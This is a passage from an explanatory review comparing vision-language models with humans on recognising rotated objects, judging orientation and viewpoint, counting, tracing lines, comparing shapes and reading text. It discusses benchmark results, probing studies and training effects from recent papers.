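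The selection of images put the machines at a disadvantage, because almost half of the turned views were ones EfficientNet had failed on. The five image-only networks averaged 54% on these views and 80% on the other turned views, while people did equally well on both. Ollikka and colleagues put EfficientNet's failure rate on random poses at 14.5%. If the test had included its failures at that rate, the five networks would have averaged roughly 76%. That is still far below the human score, so the selection explains some of the gap but not most of it.

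The same five networks scored between 91% and 100% on renderings turned by no more than 10 degrees, so the artificial look of the images does not explain the gap either. Because each object appeared both upright and turned, always without a background, the loss had to come from the pose.

Gemini's result is harder to interpret. Ollikka and colleagues warn that the 3D models were available online, so Google may have trained Gemini on images of them. Google may also have trained it on more pictures of rotated objects in general, in which case Gemini really had learned to recognise them. Google has not published enough about the training to tell. The test also left out a few images that Gemini's safety filter blocked.

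The two-choice format limits what the results show about both people and machines. One question offered "canoe" or "toaster" for a canoe in an odd pose. Anyone who could see that the object was long and narrow would choose "canoe", even if they would not have thought of the word themselves. The vision-language models could use the labels in the same way because they received them with the image. The image-only networks could not, because they processed the picture first and the researchers then compared their scores for the two labels. Part of the difference between GPT-4o and the older networks may therefore come from GPT-4o having the labels while it processed the image. The results do not show how often a person or a model would name the objects without help, or in a room full of other things.

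### Why people need more time

People scored 20 points lower on turned objects than on upright ones when they saw them for 40 milliseconds, about 10 points lower at 150 milliseconds, and no lower when they could keep looking. Longer viewing also helped with upright objects, but much less. This fits a 1985 finding by the psychologist Pierre Jolicoeur that people take longer to name a drawing of an everyday object the further it is turned from upright.

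The comparison with unlimited time has a weakness, because people had already seen the same images briefly in the first part, and this time the two labels were on the screen from the start. But extra viewing time must have helped, because the 40- and 150-millisecond groups followed the same procedure and their scores on turned objects differed by almost 19 points.

It is less clear what the brain does with that time. It may collect more evidence, since fine and coarse details reach the visual areas at different moments. It may also pass signals back from later visual areas to earlier ones, which neuroscientists call recurrence. This starts after about 80 milliseconds. Other brain regions could contribute by directing attention or moving the eyes, but Ollikka and colleagues note that this probably happens only after 150 milliseconds, too late to explain the first improvement. The experiment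 does not distinguish between these explanations.

The image-only networks cannot take longer over a difficult picture, because each image passes once through a fixed number of layers, as with a language model that must answer at once. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that recurrence might make networks more robust. Gemini's result is some evidence that recurrence is not essential. The prompt called for an answer of one or two words, which left no room for chain of thought, and Gemini 1.5 Flash still came within about a point of the human score. A network with many layers may be able to do in one pass what the brain does by going back over the image, or enough training examples may make the extra processing unnecessary. But if Google had trained Gemini on these objects, its score would be weak evidence for either possibility.

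### Similar scores, different mistakes

With 40 milliseconds to look, people scored 69.8% on turned objects, close to the image-only networks' 67.1%. To test whether a brief glance works like a single pass through a network, Ollikka and colleagues compared which images people and networks got wrong.

Simply counting agreements would be misleading, because two accurate observers will agree on most images by chance. If observers i and j are right with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected share of images on which both are right or both are wrong is

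c_exp = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)

Error consistency compares the observed agreement, c_obs, with this figure:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose two observers are each right on 70% of the images. By chance, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them. If they actually agree on 79%, then κ = (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If κ is 0, knowing which images one observer got wrong does not help predict which ones the other got wrong.

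The networks' mistakes were significantly more consistent with each other than with people's. The choice of images probably exaggerates this difference. Half of the turned views had already misled one network, and images that mislead one network tend to mislead others, so the set contains more shared network failures than a random sample would. But even at 40 milliseconds, people did about as well on the views that EfficientNet got wrong as on those it got right, so these images were not simply harder for everyone.

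The mistakes suggest what people and the networks each relied on. The networks labelled a rotated stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs resemble matches, but most people could tell from its overall structure that it wasn't one. People had trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade, which has a similar outline. The networks identified the jellyfish correctly, apparently from the pattern on its body.

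This resembles an earlier result by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who found in 2018 that networks trained on ImageNet tend to rely on texture, while people tend to rely on shape. If a picture has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, a network with a texture bias labels it "elephant". Relying on surface detail works well for ordinary photographs, and it can still work when the pose changes if the telling detail stays visible. It fails when the new pose hides that detail or makes another part look like something else. For unusual poses, this explanation rests on a handful of examples that the researchers picked after seeing the results. They say a proper test would have to change the texture of 3D objects separately from their structure.

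### Models of 2025 and 2026

The most relevant recent measurements come from two-dimensional changes to pictures, such as turning them upside down. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine openly available vision-language models on MMBench, a multiple-choice test about images. The models averaged about 88% on the original pictures. Accuracy fell by 10.3 points when the pictures were upside down and mirrored, about as much as when the colours were inverted. Saxena and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models have a strong bias towards upright pictures.

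Some of that loss has nothing to do with recognising objects. The questions and answers stayed the same, so a model asked which of two things was higher could describe the altered picture correctly and still be marked wrong. Writing in the pictures also becomes much harder to read. The models were fairly small, with at most 30 billion parameters, and the altered pictures showed no side of an object that was hidden in the original photograph.

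*4MT-VLM* (2026) tests real changes of viewpoint, but with places instead of objects. A model has to recognise a place it has already seen, and guessing scores 25%. When the viewpoint moved by 45 degrees or more, none of the fourteen openly available models scored above 31%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 39% when the wrong answers were similar to the right one, and 85% when they were much less similar. So even a recent model can fail to recognise a place from a new viewpoint if it has to rely on small differences. But telling one unfamiliar place from another is much harder than telling a bus from a boat, so these scores do not predict how well the same models would name ordinary objects.

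Models can also depend on images being upright. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a picture of a human figure made only of points of light. Turning the picture by 20 degrees was enough to disrupt all three models. This is a single example, and the dots lack the surface detail of a photographed person.

Recognising an object is also different from judging how it is turned. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) finds that strong models almost always notice that an object has rotated but have trouble judging by how much.

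In 2024, even GPT-4o could identify most of the turned objects in Ollikka and colleagues' test, so the general claim that machines fail on familiar objects from odd angles was already out of date. The remaining failures are much harder to estimate, because no published study appears to show how often GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash misnames everyday objects in random 3D poses, or whether people do better on the same pictures. To measure this, researchers would need 3D models that have never been online, poses chosen without looking at any network's mistakes, and questions that ask for a name without offering options. They would also need to put some of the objects in cluttered rooms, since an AI system that can name an overturned chair on a blank background may still miss it among other furniture.

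## Judging orientation, position and viewpoint

A system can name a chair correctly from every side and still be unable to tell which way it faces. The two tasks make opposite demands on what the system keeps from a picture. For naming, its output should stay the same when the chair turns, a property called invariance. For reporting the pose, its output has to change in step with the chair, which is called equivariance. If x is a picture of the chair, Rx is the picture after the chair has turned by R, and f is the network that converts pictures into vectors, then

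f(Rx) = f(x)  for invariance, and  f(Rx) = ρ(R) f(x)  for equivariance,

where ρ(R) is a change to the vector that depends only on the rotation.

Suppose one photograph shows a chair facing the camera and another shows it facing away. A network that is perfectly invariant to orientation produces the same vector for both. Later layers can still identify a chair from that vector, but they cannot be trained to tell which way it faces, because their input is identical. Real networks are not perfectly invariant, so researchers have to find out how much information about pose a model retains and whether the model uses it.

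### Whose left?

The question "Is the cup on the left?" has no definite answer without a frame of reference, meaning a position and a set of directions to measure from. In the camera's frame, left means the left side of the picture. People in the scene and objects with a front also have their own frames, so a car's left door is still its left door when the car faces the camera.

Suppose a photograph shows Ana at a table. In the camera's frame, a cup is one metre to the left of her and half a metre closer to the camera. Let x be the cup's distance to the right of Ana and z its distance beyond her, so that x = −1 and z = −0.5. If Ana's direction differs from the camera's by an angle φ, measured clockwise from above, the cup's distance to her own right is

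x′ = x cos φ − z sin φ

If Ana faces the same way as the camera, φ is 0 and x′ = −1, so the cup is on her left. If she faces the camera, φ is 180 degrees and x′ = 1, so it is on her right. If she faces the right edge of the picture, x′ = 0.5, so it is on her right. If she faces the left edge, x′ = −0.5, so it is on her left. In the last two cases, the answer depends entirely on depth, which is missing from the photograph.

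*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 103 models on how a string of characters looks to someone on the opposite side, which requires rotating the string by 180 degrees. Most models scored below chance, and about three quarters of the errors gave the camera's view. In separate tests, models did well at reasoning about what other people know and better than chance at rotating things, but they failed when a question required both.

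This bias varies in strength between models. *SpatialOPSD* (2026) reports scores on ViewSpatial, a benchmark that asks about directions from different viewpoints. GPT-5 scored 60.2% on relative directions from the camera's viewpoint and 48.5% from a person's. Gemini 3 Pro did better from the person's viewpoint, scoring 74.3% against 61.9% from the camera's. But it scored only 38.9% on another set of questions about a person's viewpoint that required simulating the scene.

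Comparisons with people suggest that models are particularly weak at imagining a scene from another viewpoint. *SpatialSkill* (2026) reports that on City-Cube, a benchmark about combining views, people scored 87.4% on perspective taking, while the best model result was 51.9%. The gap was about five points on the benchmark's world-knowledge questions. The best model overall in that comparison was Qwen3.5-27B, a medium-sized open model, so leading systems may come closer to human scores.

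### Noticing a rotation and measuring it

OR-Bench, the benchmark from *Rotated, but How Far?*, tests noticing a rotation separately from judging its size. It uses photographs of 73 products on a turntable, taken every 5 degrees, so the correct angles are known exactly. It excludes objects that look the same from many sides, such as symmetrical vases. The table compares people with GPT-5.4, the strongest of the twelve models tested.

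| Task | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the object has rotated | 97.9% | 100% |
| Say whether the angle is below, equal to or above 90° | 40.3% | 93.3% |
| Call the rotation small, medium or large | 53.1% | 88.9% |
| Choose the exact angle from a list | 34.6% | 56.5% |
| State the exact angle without a list | 39.5% | 56.5% |
| Find a named view, such as the back | 75.9% | 100% |
| Compare the rotations in two pairs of pictures | 56.4% | 72.1% |
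| Pick the view that a stated rotation would produce | 37.5% | 87.2% |

People also had trouble with exact angles, but their errors tended to be small, such as confusing 30 degrees with 45. Three open models that the researchers examined in detail gave 0, 90 or 180 degrees in at least 91.8% of their answers. They gave these angles even more often without any pictures, so the preference must come largely from text.

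Random guessing is too low a baseline for some of these tasks. The exact-angle questions use nine angles equally often, three of which count as small, three as medium and three as large. A model that recognised unrotated pairs and answered "90 degrees" to everything else would get two of the nine angles right, or 22.2%. Four of the twelve models scored exactly that when choosing from a list. When asked to classify the same rotations as small, medium or large, a model that recognised unrotated pairs and called everything else "medium" would score 44.4%. The twelve models averaged 40.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 53.1%, which is much weaker evidence that it can judge angles when compared with 44.4% than with the 33.3% expected from guessing.

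OR-Bench covers only rotation around a vertical axis. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of orientation with DORI, a set of 33,656 questions about 67 types of objects. Some questions require a category, such as whether a car faces the camera, and others require a precise answer, such as the angle. The best scores among 24 models were 54.2% on the category questions and 45.0% on the precise ones. Models did better with people and animals than with furniture and containers, which suggests that the models rely on cues such as faces.

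DORI's scores are harder to interpret than OR-Bench's. The 45.0% is GPT-4o's score, but the same model scored 19.0% on the supposedly easier questions, below the 25.7% expected from guessing. A model that can estimate angles should be able to tell front from back, so something other than orientation, such as the wording or the answer options, probably affected its scores. In a separate comparison, 14 experts reached up to 92%, about 20 points above the best model. Those questions had only three options, so the 92% can't be compared directly with the 54.2%.

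### Turned photographs and turned text

Models can also misjudge the orientation of a whole photograph. For *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) rotated 350 photographs by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees counter-clockwise and asked models to identify the rotation. On the larger part of the set, GPT-4o correctly identified 99% of the upright photographs, 93% of the upside-down ones and 69% of those turned by 90 degrees, but only 19% of those turned by 270 degrees.

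Those last two scores fit a model that usually detects when a picture is on its side but can't tell which way it was turned. If it always detected the rotation and then guessed the direction, the two scores would add up to about 100%, even if it guessed one direction more often, but GPT-4o's add up to 88%. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably distinguish the two rotations either.

People averaged above 97% on a subset of 50 pictures, although their answers had also helped decide which pictures to keep. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Models recognise upright pictures well, so a partial workaround for this weakness is to have software turn a photograph further in steps of 90 degrees, ask the model about each version, and take a vote. This substantially improved the weaker models' results.

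AI systems are worse at predicting how text would read after rotation than at reading the rotated text. Turned upside down, "608" reads "809", because the digits change places and the 6 becomes a 9. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine small open models on 342 pairs of this kind, using strings of one to five characters. Six of the models read both versions correctly more than 93% of the time. When the models were shown only the original and asked how it would read upside down, none of the nine scored above 6.14%.

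Most of this failure has little to do with seeing. Text-only models had the same trouble when given the characters as text. Asking them to work step by step didn't help consistently, but the study included no leading model.

### Putting several views together

A person who sees two photographs of a room can usually work out how they fit together, which requires separating changes caused by the camera's movement from changes in the room itself. *Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,000 sets of four computer-generated views. Three show the same room, and the fourth shows it after an edit, such as removing a lamp or turning a chair. The model has to identify the edited view.

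| Edit | GPT-6 Astra Pro | People |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects swapped | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| An object's identity or appearance changed | 83.2% | 97.0% |
| Room mirrored | 64.4% | 95.0% |
| Object removed | 61.4% | 98.0% |
| Object moved | 27.2% | 71.6% |
| Object rotated | 7.2% | 76.0% |
| All questions | 39.7% | 83.3% |

The overall scores depend on the mix of questions, because moved and rotated objects make up almost 60% of the set. If each kind of edit counted equally, Astra Pro would score about 56% and people about 89%. The other five models scored below the 25% expected from guessing overall.

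Astra Pro's 7.2% on rotated objects cannot come from guessing either. Cao and colleagues deliberately included unchanged views that look suspicious, for instance because other furniture hides an object. A model that compares appearances will tend to choose these views. In a 100-question trial, the researchers replaced the misleading view with a clear one from the front. Astra Pro then reached 100% on swapped and removed objects and rose from below 30% to above 60% on moved ones. The researchers did not make this change for rotated objects.

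Errors by earlier models guided the choice of misleading views, so the scores are weak evidence of how often models would fail with ordinary photographs. But people shown the same views found the edited one far more often than models did. On another 100 questions, giving a model the true camera positions raised its accuracy from 24% to 61%, so working out where each picture was taken from seems to be a large part of the difficulty.

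Leading models do much better on some other multi-view tests. *Space-X* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra answered 70.7% of one set of multi-view questions correctly and Gemini 4 Argon answered 91.7%. The paper's agent system, which gathers evidence before answering, raised the scores to 87.1% and 96.3%.

A model may also do better if it can look around. In *SpaceAct* (2026), models solve 3D tasks by acting and observing the result rather than relying on a few fixed pictures. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93.2% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 84.1%, while the seven weakest of the ten models averaged 25.6%. These results rule out a general inability to reason about space in the strongest systems. They are compatible with Astra Pro's failures on rotated objects, because a model that can act may notice and correct a wrong guess.

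### Where the information goes missing

A model may answer badly because its image encoder discards the pose, or because later layers fail to use it. The probes described earlier, which read facts from a model's internal vectors, can help show which is happening. *Rotated, but How Far?* probed the image encoders of three small open models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probes scored about 98 for whether an object had rotated, 28 to 30 for whether the rotation was small, medium or large, and 15 to 20 for the exact angle. So the encoders keep some detail about the rotation but lose much of it.

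The models then fail to use some of the information that is left. A probe given a model's vector from just before the answer judged the size of the rotation 17 to 19 points better than the model did. To test whether the unused information could help, the researchers trained a small decoder to read the size of the rotation from the encoder and insert it into the prompt as text. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average score across the eight tasks from 46.8% to 58.0%, above GPT-5.4's 54.4%. Asking the three models to reason step by step made little difference to two and lowered the score of the third.

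*S-Mind* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem with changes of viewpoint. The researchers probed a small Qwen3.5 model for the relation between two objects as seen from a position other than the camera's. When they read the scene from the camera's viewpoint and did the rotation themselves, they recovered the correct relation for 95.1% of the questions. When they tried to read the relation directly from the new viewpoint, they recovered it for only 33.4% at the model's first mention of the objects and 47.2% at its last. The model represented where the objects were from the camera's viewpoint but mostly did not convert this to the new one.

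The model also mostly did not combine separate photographs into one spatial layout. A probe could locate 60.6% of the points in the first picture, but only 11.2% of the points in the other pictures using the first picture's frame of reference. Standard training on spatial questions raised the 11.2% to 16.0% at most.

Models can misjudge viewpoint even without pictures. Suppose a text says that you see a lamp, turn right 90 degrees and see a desk, turn right 180 degrees and see a door, and then turn left 270 degrees. Since 90 + 180 − 270 = 0, you are facing the lamp again. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave models 19,591 such problems in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* People scored 100%, and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 70.0% when it had to answer at once.

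Probes recovered the direction and angle of each turn almost perfectly from most layers of the models tested. The direction the reader ends up facing was harder to recover. In vision-language models, it became clearer up to the middle layers and then less clear. In the later layers, some attention operations collected the objects mentioned in the text and others selected among them, but they often failed to connect the final direction with the object seen there.

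With chain of thought, Qwen3-VL-32B's score rose to 96.6%. When the turns are already in words, the model can add them up in writing, as with the moves along a line in the state-tracking tests. A photograph doesn't give the angles in words, which may explain why step-by-step reasoning helped much less on OR-Bench.

### Whether training closes the gap

Developers could make up for a shortage of suitable photographs by generating 3D scenes in which they know every angle and position. Training on such data raises scores, but it is less clear whether a model learns something general about space or only how to answer the kind of question it trained on.

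Narrow training can make a model worse at other spatial tasks. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Qwen3-VL-8B trained on questions about rotation gained 4.4 points on OR-Bench, but lost 8.0 on a test of spatial relations and 5.2 on SpinBench, another test of rotation and perspective. *Towards a Data-Centric Understanding of Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, with another dataset, training on viewpoint changes alone did little for less related tasks or even harmed them, while training on the whole dataset improved performance on all the outside tests.

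Broader training helps, but unevenly. Tasnim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on about 27,000 DORI questions and then tested it on other benchmarks. Its accuracy rose from 11.4% to 38.1% on judging whether objects are parallel, but only from 42.9% to 45.1% on combining views. The score for parallel objects started so low that some of the gain may come from learning how to answer that type of question. *3D Primitives are a Spatial Language for VLMs* (2026) gives clearer evidence of transfer to photographs. Training Qwen3-VL-8B only on pictures of simple synthetic shapes raised its scores on three benchmarks of real photographs by 2.1 to 9.7 points, though a weaker model gained less.

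*SpatiaLab* (2026) found that training helped models considerably on multiple-choice questions but had little effect, or a negative one, when they had to answer in their own words. Almost all the other gains reported here come from multiple-choice tests.

Cao and colleagues used different rooms for training and testing. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 21.9% before training, 33.3% after training on the answers, and 41.8% after training on both answers and explanations. The model must have learned something that works in unfamiliar rooms. But the test used the same six kinds of edits as the training, so it doesn't show whether the model would recognise other kinds of change.

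S-Mind is the most direct attempt to repair the failures found by probing. Fu and colleagues add special tokens after the pictures and train the model to store the 3D position of each part of the scene in them. When the model shifts to another viewpoint in its reasoning, it produces these tokens again to represent the scene from there. The share of points that a probe could place across pictures rose to 65.1%, and accuracy at locating points from a new viewpoint rose to 82.2%.

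The better of two S-Mind models averaged 74.0% on four spatial benchmarks, slightly above GPT-6 Astra. Removing the special tokens after training lowered the score by only 2.4 points, so the model kept most of the improvement without them. This is good evidence that training can fix some of these weaknesses even in a small model. Matching Astra is less impressive than it sounds, however, because Fu and colleagues trained their model specifically for spatial reasoning, while Astra is a general-purpose system.

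## Counting, tracing and reading what is actually there

Someone in a café can count the cups on the next table, follow a lamp's cable across the floor to its socket, pick out the lid that fits a jar, and notice that the menu spells "capuccino" with one p. None of this takes specialised knowledge. Counting requires finding every item exactly once. Following a line means staying on it where other lines cross. Matching shapes requires comparing outlines that usually have no name. Reading text as written means taking the letters from the picture, even if another word would make more sense.

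Recognising a scene does not answer any of these questions, because a model can identify a café table without determining how many cups are on it. Vision-language models do much worse than people on tests of these abilities, but how much worse depends heavily on the test.

### Four tests and their scores

HumanSightBench, the failure-selected benchmark described earlier, covers 21 abilities of this kind. Su and colleagues gave their human reviewers 60 seconds per question and removed questions that could be answered without the picture.

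*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduced ActiveVision, which has 17 tasks with five pictures each. A program first draws a figure with a known answer, such as a tangle of loops. An image generator then redraws it as a realistic scene, such as ropes on driftwood. The redrawing could have changed the right answer, but three people averaged 96.1%, so this can't have happened often.

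Two other tests compare models with children. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 questions based on textbooks and visual tests for children under 12. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 multiple-choice questions, with tasks such as reading a clock, assembling a jigsaw and following a path.

| | Best model tested | People |
|---|---|---|
| HumanSightBench | GPT-6 Astra, 65.6% (pass@3) | 100% by construction |
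| ActiveVision | GPT-5.5, 10.6% | 96.1% (three people) |
| BabyVision | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 49.7% | 94.1% (16 adults) |
| KidVis | GPT-5, 67.3 out of 100 | 95.3 out of 100 (three children aged 6–7) |

People score above 94% on all four tests, while the best model on each scores between 10.6% and 67.3%. The tests covered different models and scored them differently. On KidVis, a model can get credit by guessing among the options, while some ActiveVision tasks require a complete list in the right order. So none of these figures measures the gap between people and models in general.

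HumanSightBench is the hardest to compare with the others because of its generous pass@3 measure. A model may have answered a solved question correctly in only one of its three tries, so if P is the pass@3 score and a is the average accuracy of a single try, then

P/3 ≤ a ≤ P

For GPT-6 Astra, this gives the range of about 22% to 65.6% mentioned earlier. If all the questions were equally hard and the tries were independent, its single-try accuracy would be about 30%, since 1 − 0.7³ is 65.7%. Some questions are easier than others, so the true figure is probably higher. BabyVision's 49.7% is an average over three runs, so it needs no correction.

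ActiveVision has only 85 questions, and GPT-5.5 solved nine of them. The margin of error puts its score between about 6% and 19%, a range too wide to rank the models reliably, but the gap between models and people is clear. Without any reasoning before its answer, GPT-5.5 scored 2.4%, the same as when Zhang and colleagues left out the picture. The highest reasoning setting raised the score to 10.6% at almost a hundred times the cost.

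### Counting

People can count three or four objects at a glance. To count more, they have to look around the picture and remember which objects they have already counted.

Models did worst on counting in HumanSightBench. GPT-6 Astra solved 36 of the 131 counting questions, or 27.5%, and no other model did better. By the formula above, its accuracy on a single try was between 9.2% and 27.5%. In an earlier round of testing, Su and colleagues found that for 61.8% of the counting questions, all eight models failed on every try.

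One question was how many rings in a picture have exactly the same colour as a marked ring. The correct answer is 106. GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121, and Kimi K2.6 answered 20, 18 and 16. The models' displayed reasoning described counting by coordinates, as if they were measuring the picture, but their totals changed from one try to the next.

This example also raises a doubt about the benchmark. Su and colleagues' rules called for simplifying or removing questions that needed extensive manual counting. Unless the layout offers a quicker way, counting 106 rings in 60 seconds means counting almost two per second while checking the colour of each, which few people would find easy.

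On ActiveVision's eight counting tasks, models' answers fell further short as the true number grew. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that models glimpse the picture instead of scanning all of it. But a model that guessed a mid-range number every time would also fall short on the largest counts, so the pattern doesn't show that the models were counting.

Counting things that are partly hidden is harder still. In BabyVision, Gemini 3 Pro Preview counted clusters correctly 66.7% of the time, compared with 88.9% for adults. When it had to count the blocks in a 3D stack, including hidden ones it had to infer, it was right only 20.5% of the time. None of the other models did better on this task, and the adults made no mistakes.

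### Following a line

Three of ActiveVision's tasks require a model to list, in order, the labels, colours or crossings along a winding line. In 270 attempts across 18 runs with different models and reasoning settings, no model gave a complete and correct list.

Strict scoring, which marks a whole list wrong for a single error, does not explain this result. A model that got each step right 90% of the time would complete a six-step route, the shortest in the test, in 53% of attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that most attempts went wrong at the first or second step, rather than after the model had followed the line for a while.

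Results vary much more on simpler drawings. On one of BabyVision's line-following tasks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 83.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero. On another, in which the lines connect pairs of objects, the best of the leading commercial models scored 31.6% and adults scored 89.5%. In one example, three tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three bins. In its written reasoning, Gemini confidently traced the cup's line "down the left side" and "along the bottom", but it switched lines at a crossing and matched the cup to the wrong bin.

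People often solve such puzzles by running a finger along the line, so a test that asks for answers in words may miss some of a model's ability. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking image generators to draw the solution onto the picture. None of the three generators solved a maze, and the best one solved 18.3% of all the drawing tasks. The generators are different systems from the models that answered in words, so these results do not show how well those models would do if they could draw.

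GPT-6 Astra has the highest score for a recent model, 84.0% on the line-tracing questions in HumanSightBench. That category has only 25 questions, and the pass@3 metric counts a question as correct if any of three tries is right, which is especially generous when there are few possible answers. If a line could lead to any of three places, a model guessing at random on each try would have about a 70% chance of being right at least once. The score may still reflect real progress, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.0% with the same three tries.

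### Comparing shapes

People find the piece that fits a gap by comparing the outlines directly. In an example from BabyVision, Gemini 3 Pro Preview tried to compare the pieces in words, describing one as having a "shoulder" and another as having a narrow "neck", and chose the wrong piece. Several shapes can fit the same description, so a verbal comparison loses the small differences that determine which piece fits. On BabyVision's task of finding two identical figures among similar ones, the best model scored 26.5%. Adults scored 80%, their lowest score on any of the fine-discrimination tasks.

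GPT-5.5 could not tell shapes apart on two of ActiveVision's comparison tasks, in which a model has to name the parts that differ between two panels. Without reasoning, it found 27% of the real differences but also reported differences in 21% of the identical parts, which is little better than guessing. With reasoning set to medium or higher, it answered "none" almost every time and missed every real difference, which Zhang and colleagues describe as falling back on the safe answer.

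Models also miss shapes that appear only when a viewer takes in the whole picture. One HumanSightBench image hides a panda in zigzag stripes, and GPT-6 Astra called it a cat twice and a tiger once. But Astra scored 89.9% on the benchmark's 247 shape-recognition questions, so this error is not typical.

Low scores in this area can also come from a test's question format. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) used pictures in which one object differs from the others. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 89.2% on simple computer-drawn pictures and 47.6% on photographs. The models had to list every way the object differed, using terms such as "pattern", "focus" and "shape". In the photographs, the object often differed in several ways, so a model could spot it and still lose marks for an incomplete list.

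### Seeing what one expects

Another HumanSightBench picture contains a speech bubble with the word "cirto". GPT-6 Astra read it as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", in all three tries, and the three other models in the example made the same mistake. "Grito" is the more plausible word because the bubble has the jagged outline that comics use for shouting.

A model's language prior, which is what it expects from text or from the typical case, can override what the image shows. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Vision Language Models are Biased* by altering pictures of familiar things. They gave birds a third leg and mammals a fifth, added a stripe to the Adidas logo, and removed a piece from a chessboard. They then asked models neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" People checked the generated pictures and rejected unclear ones.

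The five models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the original pictures correctly. They averaged 17.05% on the altered pictures, and only 2.12% on the animals' legs. The perfect score on the originals doesn't show that the models counted anything, because a model that recognised a puma and answered "four" from memory would be right until the picture was altered.

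The wrong answers support this explanation. The models gave the typical number in 75.7% of all their answers, and these made up about nine in ten of the wrong ones. If the models had tried to count and made mistakes, their answers would have been too high in some cases and too low in others.

Vo and colleagues also tested what triggers the usual answer. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the altered picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points, although the thing to be counted stayed the same. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points. They conclude that the background prompts the model to give the usual answer, but removing it also reduces clutter, which could itself make counting easier.

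A model's expectations can come from the picture as well as from training. Vo and colleagues invented their own grids, so the models could not have memorised them. The number of circles per cell follows a pattern, except in one cell that they changed. In one example, that cell has two circles where the pattern calls for three, and four of the five models answered three.

On some of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the models wrote longer reasoning, then fell as the reasoning grew longer still. Models may write more when a question is harder, so the decline doesn't prove that long reasoning causes errors.

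Five-legged pumas rarely appear in unedited pictures, so the 17.05% figure is weak evidence of how often models misread ordinary photographs. But people often look closely at a picture because something may be wrong with it, as when they check a label for misprints. A model that reports what is usually there is of little use for that.

All five models date from 2025, and the evidence about their successors is indirect. Wang and colleagues describe the same behaviour with pictures such as a five-legged cat, but the models they tested also date from 2025 or earlier. The "cirto" example shows that the problem still occurred in GPT-6 Astra, but not how common it is, because Su and colleagues picked the example from questions that the leading models had failed.

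### Children and clinical norms

Comparisons with children illustrate the gap, but they rest on small samples. Chen and colleagues gave 20 of their 388 questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each age group, all from one school. Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds, a difference of about four questions.

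KidVis compares models with only three children. A sample this small matters little when the gap between people and models is as large as in ActiveVision, where all three adults scored above 94%. It matters more for a claim that a model sees like a child of a certain age, because that requires knowing how much children of that age differ from each other.

Vision researchers have also used tests with better-established norms. In late 2024, they ran 51 tests on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and had scores from healthy adults for each test. Of the 51, 29 came from sets that clinicians and psychologists use to assess people's vision. Clinicians usually consider a patient impaired on a test if the score is more than two standard deviations below the healthy average. By this standard, GPT-4o and Claude were each impaired on 18 of the 50 tests with suitable norms, and Gemini on 16.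 If scores follow a normal distribution, a healthy person would score that low on about one test in 50.

The three models were slightly better than people at naming objects, but much worse at comparing the lengths of lines or the sizes of circles and at recognising overlapping shapes. This combination would surprise clinicians if they saw it in a person, since object recognition is supposed to build on these simpler judgements. However, one or two mistakes can be enough for a score to count as "impaired" on a test where almost every healthy adult gets full marks, because the standard deviation is tiny.

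### Zooming, cropping and writing code

Most of the scores so far come from models that had to answer from the picture as they received it. Many current systems can also crop and enlarge an image or write a program to analyse it, which can make a large difference. Vo and colleagues mention BlindTest, a set of very simple visual questions on which the models in the original study scored 58.07%. OpenAI later claimed 90% for o3 and o4-mini when they could crop and zoom, although these were also newer models.

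Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on ActiveVision by giving three models a workspace in which they could write code and inspect the results.

| | Without tools | With tools | Time per question with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% | 13.9 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% | 12.5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% | 14.7 minutes |

People needed about 34 seconds per question and no tools. The models' work cost between $2.74 and $7.63 per question.

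Tools helped most with comparing shapes, where a program can cut out one outline and lay it over another. The three systems solved 43% to 66% of those questions. Tools helped much less with following lines. Out of 25 such questions, GPT-5.5 solved one, Opus 4.8 solved three and Fable 5 solved ten. None of the systems ever correctly counted the loops in a tangle.

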